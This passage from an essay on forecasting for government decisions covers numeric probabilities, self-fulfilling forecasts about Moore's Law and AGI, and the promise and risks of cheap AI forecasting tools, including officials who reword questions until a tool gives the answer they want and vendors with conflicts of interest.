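Policymakers told Ciocca and colleagues that they wanted percentages instead of words such as "likely", which US intelligence standards define as anything from 55 to 80 per cent. A minister for whom acting is worthwhile only above 70 per cent couldn't tell from "likely" whether to act. One policymaker suggested rounding to the nearest 5 per cent, which is reasonable for a forecast of job losses but would round a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe to zero.

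A fixed review date gives people a reason to read the forecast and a deadline for producing it. Some policymakers wanted forecasts on a regular schedule so they would know when to expect them. Google's managers discussed missed goals at quarterly meetings, which made it hard to ignore forecasts that gave the same goal poor odds quarter after quarter.

Governments could go further and require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Samotin and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the officials they interviewed supported this. Others feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality, and that resentment would eventually end the programme. A compromise would be to require an explanation only when the analyst's and the crowd's forecasts are on opposite sides of the break-even probability, because otherwise the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

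### Forecasts that change what they predict

Google's hiring market also shows why it is hard to judge forecasts that people use. Employees were right to expect failure while management kept to its existing plans. Once management changed those plans, anyone who had bet against the hire that quarter lost, even if the bet had helped bring about the change.

It can be impossible to publish an accurate forecast when the forecast affects what a government does. Suppose a government will act whenever the published chance of large job losses is above 30 per cent. The true chance is 40 per cent if it doesn't act and 20 per cent if it does. If forecasters publish a number above 30 per cent, the government acts and the chance is 20 per cent. If they publish 30 per cent or less, the government doesn't act and the chance is 40 per cent. No single number can therefore be correct. But the forecasters can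 publish both causal forecasts, 40 per cent without action and 20 per cent with it, and these remain correct whatever the government does.

Other forecasts help make themselves come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips. The semiconductor industry then based its shared plans on it, and companies worked to keep pace with it because they expected their rivals to. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think this was useful because it helped companies, investors and governments coordinate.

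They expect forecasts of AGI to influence the outcome in a similar way. Predictions that it will come soon attract money and talent, which may bring it closer, while predictions that it is far away may reduce investment or make governments complacent. If a published 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2035 attracted enough investment to make 60 per cent correct, and a published 30 per cent chance discouraged enough to make 30 per cent correct, forecasters would be equally accurate either way, so their scores couldn't show which forecast had been better for the world.

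Warnings about AI may already have made the outcomes they describe less likely. Some concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration became less worried once governments began to pay attention to AI risk, and earlier warnings presumably contributed to that attention. If so, the people who gave those warnings may eventually look too pessimistic partly because others listened to them.

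Publishing whichever number would have the best effects is probably a mistake, even if the forecasters' intentions are good, because readers who find out will stop trusting the forecasts. It is safer for forecasters to state how they assume people will respond to a forecast, and to keep that assumption with the forecast so that whoever scores it later knows what was being predicted.

### When conditional forecasts cost a few dollars

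In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) tried FutureSearch's AI forecaster. He asked it whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes and $8 to give a probability of 7 per cent, with reasons and 212 sources. Another company's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. These estimates could all be wrong, but an official can now get a reasoned first estimate during a meeting.

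Analysts could then ask questions that were previously too expensive. At $8 each, forecasts for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no common causes would cost about $8,200, roughly what Karger and colleagues paid ten experts for one survey. Supporters also hope officials can give AI systems confidential documents and repeat a forecast whenever the options change.

AI forecasting systems would help with late forecasts and missing reasons. But hardly any of the officials in the intelligence study blamed difficulty of use or lack of transparency, and a forecast that is easier to produce is still useful only if someone has a decision to make. AI systems might help a little with threatened egos, since a manager can consult one in private without creating a public record of colleagues' mistakes. They have also done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so an official could quickly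 get many poor answers.

Forecasts that take little effort to produce are also easy to abuse. Suppose an official wants the $90 million system and needs a forecast above 30 per cent. If each rewording of the question has an independent one-in-ten chance of producing one, an official who tries 20 wordings has about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). The ministry can prevent this by recording the wording and the number of runs before anyone sees an answer.

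In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) worries about who controls the forecasting systems. People often make predictions to shape the future, and some of the world's most powerful companies own the AI models. The conflict of interest is most obvious when a government uses a company's model to forecast the effects of regulating that company. Using models from several companies would help, but not if those companies all benefit from the same answer.

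Harford also worries that officials who only read the AI's answer will miss the benefits of doing the work themselves. Scenario exercises bring experts and decision-makers together to think about the future, and Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. The labour ministry could keep some of both benefits by having its advisers write down their own forecasts and reasons before they see the AI's, then using the meeting to discuss where they differ.
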